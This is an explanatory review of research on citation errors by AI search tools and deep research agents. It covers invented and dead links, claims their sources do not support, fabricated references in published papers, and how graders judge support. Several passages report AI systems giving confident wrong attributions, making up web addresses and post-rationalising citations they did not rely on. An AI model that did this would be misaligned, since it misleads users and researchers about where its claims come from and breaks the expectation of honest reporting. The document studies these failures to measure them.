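*AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (CJR, March 2025), a study by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, tested whether eight AI search tools could identify articles from excerpts. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from every article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its top three results.

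The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries. The share ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. DeepSeek credited excerpts to the wrong source in 115 of 200 answers. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers.

Some tools identified the article but still gave a bad link. In Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 links led to error pages, and it often made up an address even when it had found the right article. Grok 2 tended to link to a publisher's homepage. Other tools linked to copies on sites such as Yahoo News, which sent readers to a republisher instead of the newsroom that did the reporting, though the text may be the same.

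The test was harder than ordinary use in some ways. The tools had to trace a given passage back to its source, whereas a search-based answer normally starts from pages the chatbot has already found. Some publishers also blocked the chatbots' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, so a tool might have had no direct access to the article, though it could still have reported that it couldn't identify it. The researchers ran each query only once.

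Later tests on general questions have found far fewer bad links. Amani and colleagues classed only 1–2% of the links in their data as invented. These tests used a different task from the Tow Center's, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to better tools rather than an easier task.

### Invented and dead links

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) used the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, to distinguish invented web addresses from those of real pages that have since disappeared. They classed a link as invented if it was dead and the archive had no copy of the page.

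They applied this test to more than 23,000 links from ten systems. Eight were models with ordinary web search, and two were *deep research* agents, which search repeatedly and then write a long report. The results for five of the systems show the range:

| System | Links | Dead, including invented | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
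| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Rao and colleagues report that, of all links combined, the deep research agents invented 10.7% of theirs and the ordinary search models 4.8%. But nearly three-quarters of the agents' links came from Google's Gemini agent, which invented links almost three times as often as the same model with ordinary search. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than the average search model, so the data do not show that deep research in general leads to more invention.

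Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may combine the addresses of several pages into a plausible new one. OpenAI's agent may avoid this by citing only pages it has visited, but the researchers could not inspect either system to find out.

The archive is also an imperfect test because it does not hold every page that ever existed. Amani and colleagues used a similar method and classed some links as invented even though a search engine had returned them. Some of these links were probably to real pages that disappeared before anyone archived them, so the reported rates may be too high.

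An invented link can accompany a true statement. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment reports, describes a report that correctly said the software company Synopsys bought Ansys for $35 billion. The link for this figure was dead, and the Wayback Machine had no record of the page.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix, because a program can test every address before the reader sees the answer. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that did this and let them replace the bad links. The share of dead links fell from 5–16% to under 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, did worse because it kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. The tool could not classify 10–20% of the links, often because a website blocked automated visits or required payment.

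### When the page is real but does not support the claim

A link checker cannot detect whether a page supports the sentence that cites it. Another investment report in *Deep FinResearch Bench* stated that Britain's competition regulator had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. The report linked to the regulator's own page on the case, but that page gives the closing date as 3 November.

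Such mismatches are common in deep research reports. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic, but an automated judge found that the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. SourceCheckup, a program that compares medical answers with their sources, has also found many unsupported statements in search-based answers.

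More searching did not help in a test by Onweller and colleagues, who raised the maximum number of searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150. The share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while nearly all the links still worked. The researchers think the models mix up their sources when they have too much material to combine.

Part of the fall may come from how the researchers matched links to claims. If several sentences came before a link, their program treated the link as support for all of them. A longer report with fewer links per sentence would then get a worse score, even if each link was meant to cover only the sentence just before it.

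Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors in three openly available research systems to the steps that caused them. In these systems, some models summarise web pages, others turn the summaries into notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. The researchers compared sentences from each model with the material it had received, which let them separate new errors from those already in that material.

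When a system called MS-Agent summarised one page at a time, only 0.9% of the sentences in its summaries had a mistake. In Nvidia's AI-Q, one model summarised all the pages from a query together, and 62.0% of its sentences had a mistake, such as an unsupported statement or a missing citation. These figures come from different systems and models, so the number of pages may not explain the whole gap.

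In AI-Q, the orchestrator, the model that writes the final reports, introduced 84.7% of the errors in them. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its material did not support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source or using a note that had no source. Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator to avoid uncited material and gave it extracts from the original pages instead of another model's notes. Together, these changes raised the share of claims with adequate citations by about five percentage points.

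## How many invented references reach published papers?

Published papers contain a much smaller share of invented references than chatbots' answers do. Researchers find many of their references without a chatbot. Those who use one may check its suggestions, discard the works they can't find and correct the rest, and editors may catch some of what remains. The published rate is therefore a product of three shares:

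published rate = share of references taken from a chatbot × share of those that are invented × share of the invented ones that survive checking

If 5% of references come from a chatbot, 20% of those are invented, and 40% of the invented ones reach publication, then 0.4% of published references are invented. Tests of chatbots measure only the second of these rates, so researchers have to audit published papers to find the overall rate.

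Careful authors can still miss invented references. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, described a case in an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. A chatbot added an invented reference to a commentary that Topaz had asked it to polish. Topaz checked every citation and missed it, but the journal's editor questioned it.

### Counting the excess

In May 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues posted the widest audit so far, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (life sciences) and SSRN (social sciences) mainly hold preprints, which authors post before peer review. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds biomedical papers. The researchers took a random 10% of its open-access papers and removed any preprints.

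They matched references by title alone, so they left out the 18.2% that gave no title. A program first looked up each title in the combined records of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It accepted near-identical titles and pairs in which the longer title began or ended with the shorter one. GPT-4o-mini then removed references to news articles, reports and other non-academic works. It also reread the raw text of unmatched references in case the program had extracted the wrong title, and the program searched again. This left 1.54% of the references unmatched.

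Finally, the researchers searched Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if the search returned the paper itself, a citation-only record with at least three citations, or at least three records containing the exact title. The minimum of three keeps an invented reference from passing just because Google Scholar has indexed the paper that cites it.

Doubtful references tend to count as real under these rules. The altered Self-Refine reference that İlter found would probably pass, because its title begins with the real paper's title.

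Even so, some real works match nothing, such as articles in foreign-language journals whose titles the citing author has translated. The unmatched share was low and fairly steady before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but it was not zero. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimate only how far it has risen since that month:

chance that a reference is unmatched = constant + *ε*ₜ + venue effect

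Here *ε*ₜ is the rise by month *t*. The venue effect allows for journals and conferences that are always hard to match, so that citing them more often is not mistaken for hallucination. Multiplying *ε*ₜ by the number of references in that month gives the estimated number that are hallucinated.

Suppose 0.30% of references were unmatched in November 2022 and 0.69% are unmatched now, with no change in the venues cited. The excess of 0.39 percentage points would mean that about 57% of today's unmatched references (0.39 ÷ 0.69) are hallucinated, but the method can't identify which ones.

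| Collection | References in the audit | Estimated hallucination rate, August 2025 | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 260 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 480 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 50 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 370 |

SSRN's rate showed the same rise when the researchers kept only social science papers, so the recent influx of papers from other fields does not fully explain why the rate is high.

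Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 hallucinated references for the whole of 2025, but that number is less exact than it looks. They projected the last months of the year from an exponential curve. They must also have scaled up the monthly counts for PubMed Central, which are too high to come from a 10% sample. An invented reference can count twice if it appears in both a preprint and the published version of the same paper.

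### Could something else explain the rise?

The best evidence that the missing works don't exist comes from a manual check. Eight students searched the web, without AI tools, for 100 unmatched references from each of the four collections, all from the third quarter of 2025. In each, the share they judged non-existent was consistent with the share the excess method predicts. With samples of 100, each result could be off by about ten percentage points, but gaps in the databases are still unlikely to explain most of the rise.

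Indexing delays could still explain a little of the trend. Recent works have had less time to enter databases or collect three citations. Zhao and colleagues found the same trend when they required only two citations, though that rule also favours older works.

Errors in reading the reference lists could also be a cause, as İlter's retracted 17% shows. Zhao and colleagues compared their two main ways of extracting references on 2,201 arXiv papers. Of the references that either method found, 6.5% appeared in only one list. That is far larger than the 0.39% they were trying to measure, so their estimate depends on such errors staying about as common over time. The steady rate before ChatGPT suggests that they did.

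None of these checks shows who or what invented a reference. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, traced a non-existent work to papers dated 2019 and 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. Authors may also copy an invented reference from somebody else's list. Paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of often fabricated papers, may have become more active for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

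In other cases, a chatbot garbles a reference to a real work. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, an investigation for *Nature*, note that authors may ask a chatbot only to format their reference list and not realize that it has reworded some entries. If it changes a title enough, the audit counts the work as non-existent, even though the author may have read it.

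To test whether AI was responsible, Zhao and colleagues compared the hallucination rate in each arXiv subfield with its estimated use of AI in writing. They used Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, to score 127,182 abstracts. Subfields with more AI-written text had higher hallucination rates (*r* = 0.441), and a different detection method gave a similar result (*r* = 0.363). Individual papers showed the same pattern.

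Neither extraction errors nor a general growth in careless referencing easily explains this. But correlations of this size account for only 13–19% of the variation between subfields. An abstract also doesn't show how the authors compiled their references, because a careful researcher may use a chatbot only to improve the English. Subfields that use AI heavily may also cite more recent work, in which case indexing delays would contribute to the correlation. AI is the most likely main cause, but the audit can't show what share of the excess it accounts for.

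The timing fits less well, because the steep rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz found a similar delay in biomedical journals and points out that papers there usually take 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication. But publication time can't explain why preprints show the same delay. Researchers may have taken a while to start using chatbots for their references.

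### What moderation and peer review catch

Zhao and colleagues also obtained 30,981 submissions that arXiv had rejected. These had a higher hallucination rate than the accepted papers, but an estimated 78.8% of hallucinated references still passed moderation.

ArXiv's moderators don't normally check references. They usually start from the title and abstract, although software also flags submissions with unusual bibliographies. Even so, the rejected submissions seem to have contained about a fifth of the hallucinated references. They had only 1.1 million references, compared with 44 million in the arXiv papers that Zhao and colleagues audited. Moderators may remove many invented references by rejecting poor papers. Tay reports that arXiv has since announced one-year bans for authors whose papers show clear signs of unchecked AI output, including hallucinated references.

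The researchers compared bioRxiv preprints with their published versions to see how many hallucinated references journals catch. Of the 9,245 preprints with at least one unmatched reference, 3,992 had been published elsewhere by December 2025, and PubMed Central had the full text of 2,241 of these under a suitable licence. An estimated 85.3% of the hallucinated references in those 2,241 preprints remained in the published versions.

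The 85.3% figure covers only papers that a journal or conference accepted. A paper that an editor rejected because of its references would be in the sample only if another journal published it. The figure therefore shows that reviewers and editors seldom correct invented references in the papers they accept, but not how many papers with invented references they reject.

Journals may reject many manuscripts with invented references before publication. Naddaf and Quill report that a checking tool from the company Grounded AI flags about ten times as many problematic citations in submitted manuscripts as in published papers. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, told them that the journal rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She uses plagiarism software to find suspicious references and then checks them by hand.

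A journal's prestige offers only limited protection against invented references. In Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample, hallucination rates were markedly lower in the tenth of journals with the highest impact and higher in the bottom tenth. Between these extremes, rates varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

Topaz told 林 that 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references in an audit for *The Lancet* had not been corrected or retracted by the time of the audit.

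### Why other audits give different rates

In that audit, Topaz, Roguin and colleagues covered nearly 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* reprints much of their letter.

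These rates are far below those of Zhao and colleagues, although both teams used PubMed Central. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample have about 51 references each, so the August 2025 rate of 0.27% implies more than 1,000 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues found 51 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of that year.

Much of this gap probably arises because Topaz and colleagues checked only the 77% of references that carried a PubMed number. An invented work has no such number, so they could find an invented reference only if it carried another paper's number. In a sample checked by hand, 91% of the references they had flagged as fabricated were fabricated. They did not measure how many fabrications they missed, so their audit is better evidence of the rising trend than of the total.

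*HalluCitation Matters* covers 17,842 papers from three series of computational linguistics conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP). A program flagged 2,950 papers with at least one reference whose title it couldn't match, and the researchers checked these by hand. Only one in ten (295 papers) contained a hallucinated reference. Of these, 20 were from 2024 (0.28% of that year's papers) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). The program mainly checked references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv, so the true numbers are probably higher.

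The published counts also allow a rough test of the excess method. The program flagged 0.44% of references in 2024 and 0.63% in 2025. At the 2024 rate, it would have flagged about 1,960 references in 2025, but it flagged 2,804, an excess of about 840. The 295 papers confirmed by hand contain 822 flagged references. The researchers stopped checking each paper once they found one hallucinated reference, so nobody knows how many of the 822 were invented. If most were, the excess method's estimate of 840 would be about right.

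Other audits of computer science papers have also found problems in a few per cent of them:

| Audit | What counts as a fault | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|
| *HalluCitation Matters* | No such work, or a similar one with at least two wrong details | 2.6% in 2025 |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | No valid record of the work, and details that are demonstrably false | 2.3% at one education conference in 2026 |
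| Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References* | No such work, or a substantially wrong author list | About 5% at NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025, counting only papers with two or more faults |

The last rate is the highest even though it excludes papers with only one fault. This may be partly because Russinovich and colleagues count references that give a real title but the wrong authors. They also used an automated tool, RefChecker. In a small test by Badalova and Mayr, a tool of that name wrongly flagged half of the sound references. However, Russinovich and colleagues used a narrower definition and checked unresolved cases with a web search.

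Naddaf and Quill offer a rough estimate for publishing as a whole. Grounded AI's tool ranked more than 4,000 publications from five large publishers by how suspicious their references looked, and *Nature*'s reporters checked the top 100. In 65 of these, at least one reference seemed to point to a work that didn't exist. Those 65 are about 1.6% of all the publications ranked. If the same share held for the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain such a reference. The real number may well be higher, because the reporters did not check several hundred others that the tool rated as risky.

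All these audits cover papers written with chatbots from 2025 or earlier. Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that Stanford researchers have since found that the newest models almost never cite non-existent works. If so, the rate of invented references in published papers could start to fall, but only after researchers switch to those models and their papers get through peer review.

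## How is it decided whether a source supports the claim?

A database search can show that a cited work exists, but someone has to read the work to tell whether it supports the claim. A grader splits the answer into claims, pairs each claim with its source, obtains the source's text, finds the relevant passage and chooses a label such as "supported" or "unsupported". Each step involves a choice, so two careful graders can reach opposite verdicts on the same citation.

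### A constructed claim

In this invented example, a chatbot writes:

> Daily walking lowers blood pressure by 5 points in older adults and helps them sleep better (Trial A; Study B).

Trial A tested daily walking in 300 people over 65. According to its abstract, their systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading) fell. A table in the full text gives the average fall as 4.6 points, and a later page gives 2.1 points for people already taking medication. Study B, which did not measure blood pressure, found that people over 65 slept better after a month of daily walks.

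| Choice | Verdict with the first option | Verdict with the second option |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the whole sentence, or split it into two claims | Trial A does not support the sentence | Trial A supports the claim about blood pressure |
| Judge the sources separately, or together | Neither source supports the sentence | The two sources support the sentence |
| Read only the abstract of Trial A, or the full text | Nothing supports "5 points" | The table supports "5 points" |
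| Use the page on medication, or the main table | The trial contradicts "5 points" | The trial supports "5 points" |
| Read the number strictly, or charitably | 4.6 is not 5, so the claim is wrong | 4.6 rounds to 5, so the claim is fine |
| Allow "partially supported", or only two labels | Trial A partially supports the sentence | Trial A does not support the sentence |

A grader who rejects the claim because of the medication figure has made an error by using the wrong passage. Whether 4.6 may be rounded to 5 is a matter of convention, and a study should state which convention its graders followed.

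### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a common standard for support, called "Attributable to Identified Sources" (AIS). A sentence meets the standard if an ordinary reader would accept it with the words "According to the source" in front.

The grader first has to know what the sentence means. A grader can't test "He was 25 years old" without context. If the conversation was about the musician George Harrison, the full claim might be that Harrison was 25 when the album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A source that says Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and the album came out in November 1968 supports this claim, even if it doesn't state his age.

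AIS allows some inference, but people differ in how much they can infer. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes, and the source lists the lengths of three films. The grader has to add the numbers, know that these three films make up the trilogy, and assume that all three lengths are for the cinema versions.

In tests by Rashkin and colleagues, annotators first read a piece of machine-written text without its source and said whether they could understand it. They saw the source only if they said yes. The team found it crucial to hide the source at first, because it can help readers fill gaps in an unclear sentence.

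Five annotators then judged each item, and the majority decided. A text failed if any part of it was unsupported, even if the only fault was a misleading phrase, missing context or a slightly altered detail. The annotators could set an item aside if the source required expert knowledge, which would rule out many medical and legal sources.

### Splitting the answer and pairing claims with sources

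AIS can apply to a single sentence or to a whole answer. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) applied it to each sentence in answers from four AI search engines. Liu, Zhang and Liang acknowledge that a sentence can make several claims, each with its own source. For example, a sentence saying that cups can be made of glass or plastic could cite one source for glass and another for plastic.

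Grading a sentence as a whole can undervalue citations placed within it. *ALiiCE* (2024), which presents a way to grade such citations, describes a sentence with two claims and two sources. One source supports both claims and the other supports only the second. A program that judges the whole sentence marks the second source as redundant, although it is a reasonable citation for the second claim.

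Splitting sentences into claims also changes the score. If an answer is one sentence with two claims and the source supports only one of them, the answer scores 0% when the grader counts sentences and 50% when it counts claims.

The grader then has to decide which claims a citation covers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models clinical questions and told them to back each claim with a word-for-word quote from a guideline. When a citation counted only for the nearest claim before it, 49.6% of GPT-4.1-mini's claims had a citation. When a citation could count for up to five claims before it, going back no further than the previous citation, the share rose to 86.3%. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put its citations at the end of the answer. GPT-5-mini cited something for every claim, so the rule made no difference to its score.

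A generous rule for pairing claims with sources counts more of a chatbot's claims as cited, but it can also hurt the chatbot's results because graders then check a source against sentences it may not have been meant to support. This may have happened in Onweller and colleagues' test of research agents.

### How much of the source the grader reads

Some graders read only part of the source. Liu and colleagues point out in *How Are Citations Wrong?* that earlier collections of test cases often used only abstracts as evidence. A claim about a detail that appears only in the full text then looks unsupported.

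Web pages can also change between the chatbot's visit and the grader's. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, two reviewers judged each page as it stood on the day of the review and did not systematically look for archived copies.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows how much the verdict can depend on the amount of text. They used GPT-4o-mini to write 222 questions from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. For each question, every model received the same guideline sections, so differences in search could not affect the results.

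A program checked that each quote really appeared in the cited section, allowing for small differences in formatting and for gaps marked with an ellipsis. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then judged whether the quotes alone supported the claim. If they left out a detail, DeepSeek searched the sections for the missing evidence. The table gives the results for six of the 14 models, as shares of all their claims:

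| Model | Has a genuine quote | Quotes support at least part | Quotes support everything | Quotes or the rest of the sections support everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
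| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Depending on the rule, Claude Opus 5 supported 98%, 85% or 37% of its claims. Most of the claims that fell short included details that the quotes left out. For example, it wrote that a patient should start low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy, but the passage it quoted recommended the aspirin and did not include a start time. The claim may well be right, but a doctor could not confirm it from the quote.

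Claude Opus 5 also wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, so each of its quotes had more to support. Length explains only part of the gap, because even among sentences of fewer than 25 words, the quotes fully supported 59% of Opus 5's claims and 81% of GPT-5.4's.

The results also depend on the run and the instructions. Opus 5's fully supported share was about 43% in two more runs, instead of 37%. Most models improved when Zhang and colleagues explicitly told them that the quotes had to support every point of a claim.

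To check DeepSeek's verdicts, two people separately labelled 70 cases without seeing its verdicts. Their agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.853, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their agreement with DeepSeek was similar, at 0.858 and 0.810. Both annotators co-wrote the paper, so this is good evidence that DeepSeek applied the rules as the team intended, but weaker evidence that outsiders would apply them the same way.

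A grader can wrongly accept a citation when it checks the wrong part of the right document. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) altered real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs. When the citation pointed to an unrelated case, the 14 model set-ups tested caught 93–100% of the errors. When Verma changed only the page number, so that the model received a different page from the right case, they caught 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. The models tended to accept a page if it dealt with the same legal topic.

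Some of the altered pages may still have supported the claim. But in a small sample, legal analysts agreed with Verma's expected labels 84–88% of the time, which is too high for such pages to explain most of the misses.

When told to look for support on the cited page itself, the models caught more errors but also rejected more sound citations. The models already differed in how often they made each kind of error. On court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 63% of the wrong pages but flagged only 4% of sound citations, while GPT-4o missed 39% and flagged 35%.

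### Choosing a label

Many studies have a label for partial support, but they define it differently. In the testicular cancer study, a source that covered only the broader topic counted as partial support. Liu, Zhang and Liang require the source to support some of the information in the statement. If a general page about testicular cancer were cited for a survival rate that it does not mention, it would count as partial support under the first rule and no support under the second.

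The testicular cancer study also gave each source a single label, even if the chatbot had cited it for several statements. The reviewers considered all the statements together and chose the label conservatively, so a source that supported most of them could still be labeled as only partial support.

How strictly to read a claim is harder to define. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a sentence states that a new dataset had 300 more annotations than an older one, but the source gives totals of 1,593 and 1,315, a difference of 278. The researchers labelled this a numeric error. Claude Sonnet 5.5 calculated the difference correctly but accepted 300 as a reasonable approximation.

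In another case, the researchers graded more leniently than GPT-6.1 Sol. A sentence said that a dataset contained "user questions". The source did not mention user questions, but it described training data for a program that recognises what users want. The researchers thought this implied questions from users and accepted the citation. GPT-6.1 Sol labelled the evidence as partial, and only three of the eight models tested agreed with the researchers. Liu and colleagues suggest adding an explicit rule for implied support.

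### Which errors models recognise

Those two cases come from a collection of 1,453 citations, mainly from machine learning papers. Liu and colleagues sorted 949 incorrect ones into their nine categories. They gave each citing sentence, the relevant source passage and the category definitions to eight models, and asked each model to choose one of ten labels.

The table shows the results with step-by-step reasoning switched on. The F1 score for a category has a maximum of 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the cases in that category and rarely applies the label wrongly.

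| Category | What is wrong | Cases | F1, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Nothing | 504 | 0.78–0.86 |
| No evidence | The source contains nothing on the point | 431 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Numeric error | A number is different | 85 | 0.73–0.87 |
| Opposite | The finding is reversed | 92 | 0.62–0.75 |
| Entity error | A name or other specific detail is different | 116 | 0.39–0.55 |
| Tortured phrase | An odd phrase replaces a standard term, such as "device learning" for "machine learning" | 47 | 0.26–0.82 |
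| Over-generalisation | The claim is broader than the finding | 74 | 0.28–0.53 |
| Over-specific | The claim is narrower than the finding | 61 | 0.17–0.52 |
| Partial evidence | The source covers only part of the claim | 25 | 0.19–0.43 |
| Other | The error fits no other category | 18 | 0.00–0.06 |

The models did best when the source had nothing to do with the claim. They had much more trouble when a claim went slightly beyond its source, although reasoning helped. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score for over-generalisation rose from 0.03 without reasoning to 0.39 with it. Models also struggled with some simple errors because they silently corrected an odd phrase or a wrong name and then judged the corrected sentence.

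A model with a low F1 score may have recognised that a citation was faulty but put the error in the wrong category. Liu and colleagues report that the models distinguished correct from incorrect citations 95–98% of the time, but this does not fit the scores in the table. The F1 scores for the "correct" label are 0.78 to 0.86, which imply an accuracy of roughly 80–92%, and combining the error categories does not change which citations a model called correct.

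The test was also easier than real grading in one respect, because the models received the relevant passage instead of having to find it. People had made the incorrect citations by distorting correct ones, so the mix of errors may differ from that in real papers.

Real errors can be subtle. The same paper describes a review that counted how many focus groups researchers had used in their studies. The review made no recommendation, but another article cited it as recommending a particular number. The same team later examined 205 articles that cited the review and found that about half had presented its descriptive findings as advice. A grader who checked only the topic would probably have approved those citations.

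### Citation recall and precision

To turn verdicts on individual citations into scores for a chatbot, Liu, Zhang and Liang defined two measures:

citation recall = statements that their sources fully support ÷ statements that need support

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

In their view, every statement about the world needs support, even an obvious one. A citation that supports only part of a statement counts towards precision if the sources together support the whole statement and none of them does so alone. Suppose that an answer has four sentences and five citations:

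| Sentence | What the sources support | Fully supported? | Citations that count towards precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A supports one half and B the other | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| 2 | C supports all of it, D only half | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| 3 | E supports half of it | No | 0 of 1 |
| 4 | It has no source | No | None |

Recall is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%, and precision is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. A chatbot needs to do well on both. If it cited every page on the internet after each sentence, its recall would be high and its precision very low. If it cited one good source for one sentence and nothing for the rest, its precision would be high and its recall very low.

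Liu, Zhang and Liang had people grade Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in early 2023, and found average recall of 51.5% and average precision of 74.5%. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but the measures are still used.

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated both measures with a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. For recall, the model reads all of a sentence's sources as one joined text. *ALiiCE* warns that this text can be too long for such a model to read in full, so it may judge wrongly.

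For precision, Gao and colleagues call a citation irrelevant if it can't support the sentence alone and the other sources are enough without it. This rule also gives 60% in the example above, but the two rules would differ if the first sentence gained another source, F, which supports the same half as B. Liu, Zhang and Liang would count all three citations. Under Gao and colleagues' rule, B is irrelevant because A and F are enough, and F is irrelevant because A and B are enough. Only A counts, so adding F cuts the sentence's precision from 100% to 33%. Gao and colleagues did not want to penalise redundant sources, and they acknowledge that their rule does not handle partial support well.

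A stricter measure counts an answer as supported only if its sources back every statement in it. SourceCheckup, an automated system that Wu and colleagues described in *Nature Communications* in 2025, checks medical answers against the web sources they cite. In Zhang and colleagues' summary of its main finding, a language model used as the judge rated half or more of the answers as not fully supported.

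Such a figure is possible even if fewer than half of the statements lacked support, because one fault is enough to fail an answer, as with whole reference lists. Longer answers will therefore fail more often even if each statement is just as reliable.

### Support, truth and actual use

A source can support a false claim. Rashkin and colleagues avoid judging whether a statement is true, and leave the quality of the source to separate checks. If a source gives the wrong birth year for George Harrison, a chatbot that cites the source and repeats the error passes their AIS (Attributable to Identified Sources) test.

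A true claim can also lack support. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT answered questions either with retrieved passages or from memory. For the answers from memory, a program attached the passage that best matched each sentence. Answers written with passages contained 40.4% of the expected facts, and those from memory contained a similar 38.3%. But the cited passages fully supported 73.6% of the sentences written with passages and only 26.7% of those written from memory. The share of unsupported claims is therefore a poor estimate of the share of false ones.

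Support also doesn't show that the model used the source. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation *correct* if the source supports the statement, and *faithful* if the model relied on the source. A model may instead answer from what it learned in training and then cite a passage that happens to match, which they call *post-rationalisation*. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

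Whether a model took its answer from the cited source or from memory matters little to someone who only wants to check a fact, because a supporting passage is useful either way. It matters more to someone who relies on a chatbot to report what a set of documents contains, because a model that answers from memory may give the same answer when the documents contradict it. A grader who compares only the finished sentence with the source cannot tell where the answer came from.

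Rewarding a model for correct answers does not seem to solve this problem. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, compared a model with three search agents trained from that model using rewards for correct answers. On questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven was unfaithful. The agents did no better than the original model, and one did slightly worse.

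## How far do human graders agree about citations?

Researchers measure how much a verdict depends on the grader by having at least two people grade the same citations separately, then comparing their verdicts before any discussion. This check is important for any error rate based on human judgement. Many studies also test automated graders against human verdicts, called *gold labels*, which are less reliable if the human graders disagreed.

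Graders usually agree well on whether a source exists, but less consistently on whether it supports a claim. The published figures are hard to compare because the same verdicts can score high on one measure of agreement and low on another.

### Four measures of agreement

Suppose Ana and Ben each label the same 100 citations "supported" or "unsupported". They agree that 90 are supported and 2 are unsupported. They disagree about the other 8, with each accepting 4 that the other rejects.

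*Percentage agreement* is the share of citations that got the same verdict from Ana and Ben, (90 + 2) ÷ 100, or 92%. It doesn't account for agreement by chance. Ana and Ben each accepted 94 citations, so they would have agreed about most of them even if each had picked those 94 at random.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

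The chance that both say "supported" at random is the product of their two shares, and the same goes for "unsupported":

chance agreement = 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 ≈ 0.887

kappa = (0.920 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.29

*Gwet's AC1*, named after the statistician Kilem Gwet, uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance. Gwet assumed that graders guess only at hard cases, and the estimate treats lopsided verdicts as a sign that few cases were hard. With two labels and an average share *p* of "supported" verdicts:

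chance agreement = 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 ≈ 0.113

AC1 = (0.920 − 0.113) ÷ (1 − 0.113) ≈ 0.91

*Specific agreement* deals with one label at a time. It estimates how likely one grader is to give a citation that label if the other has done so:

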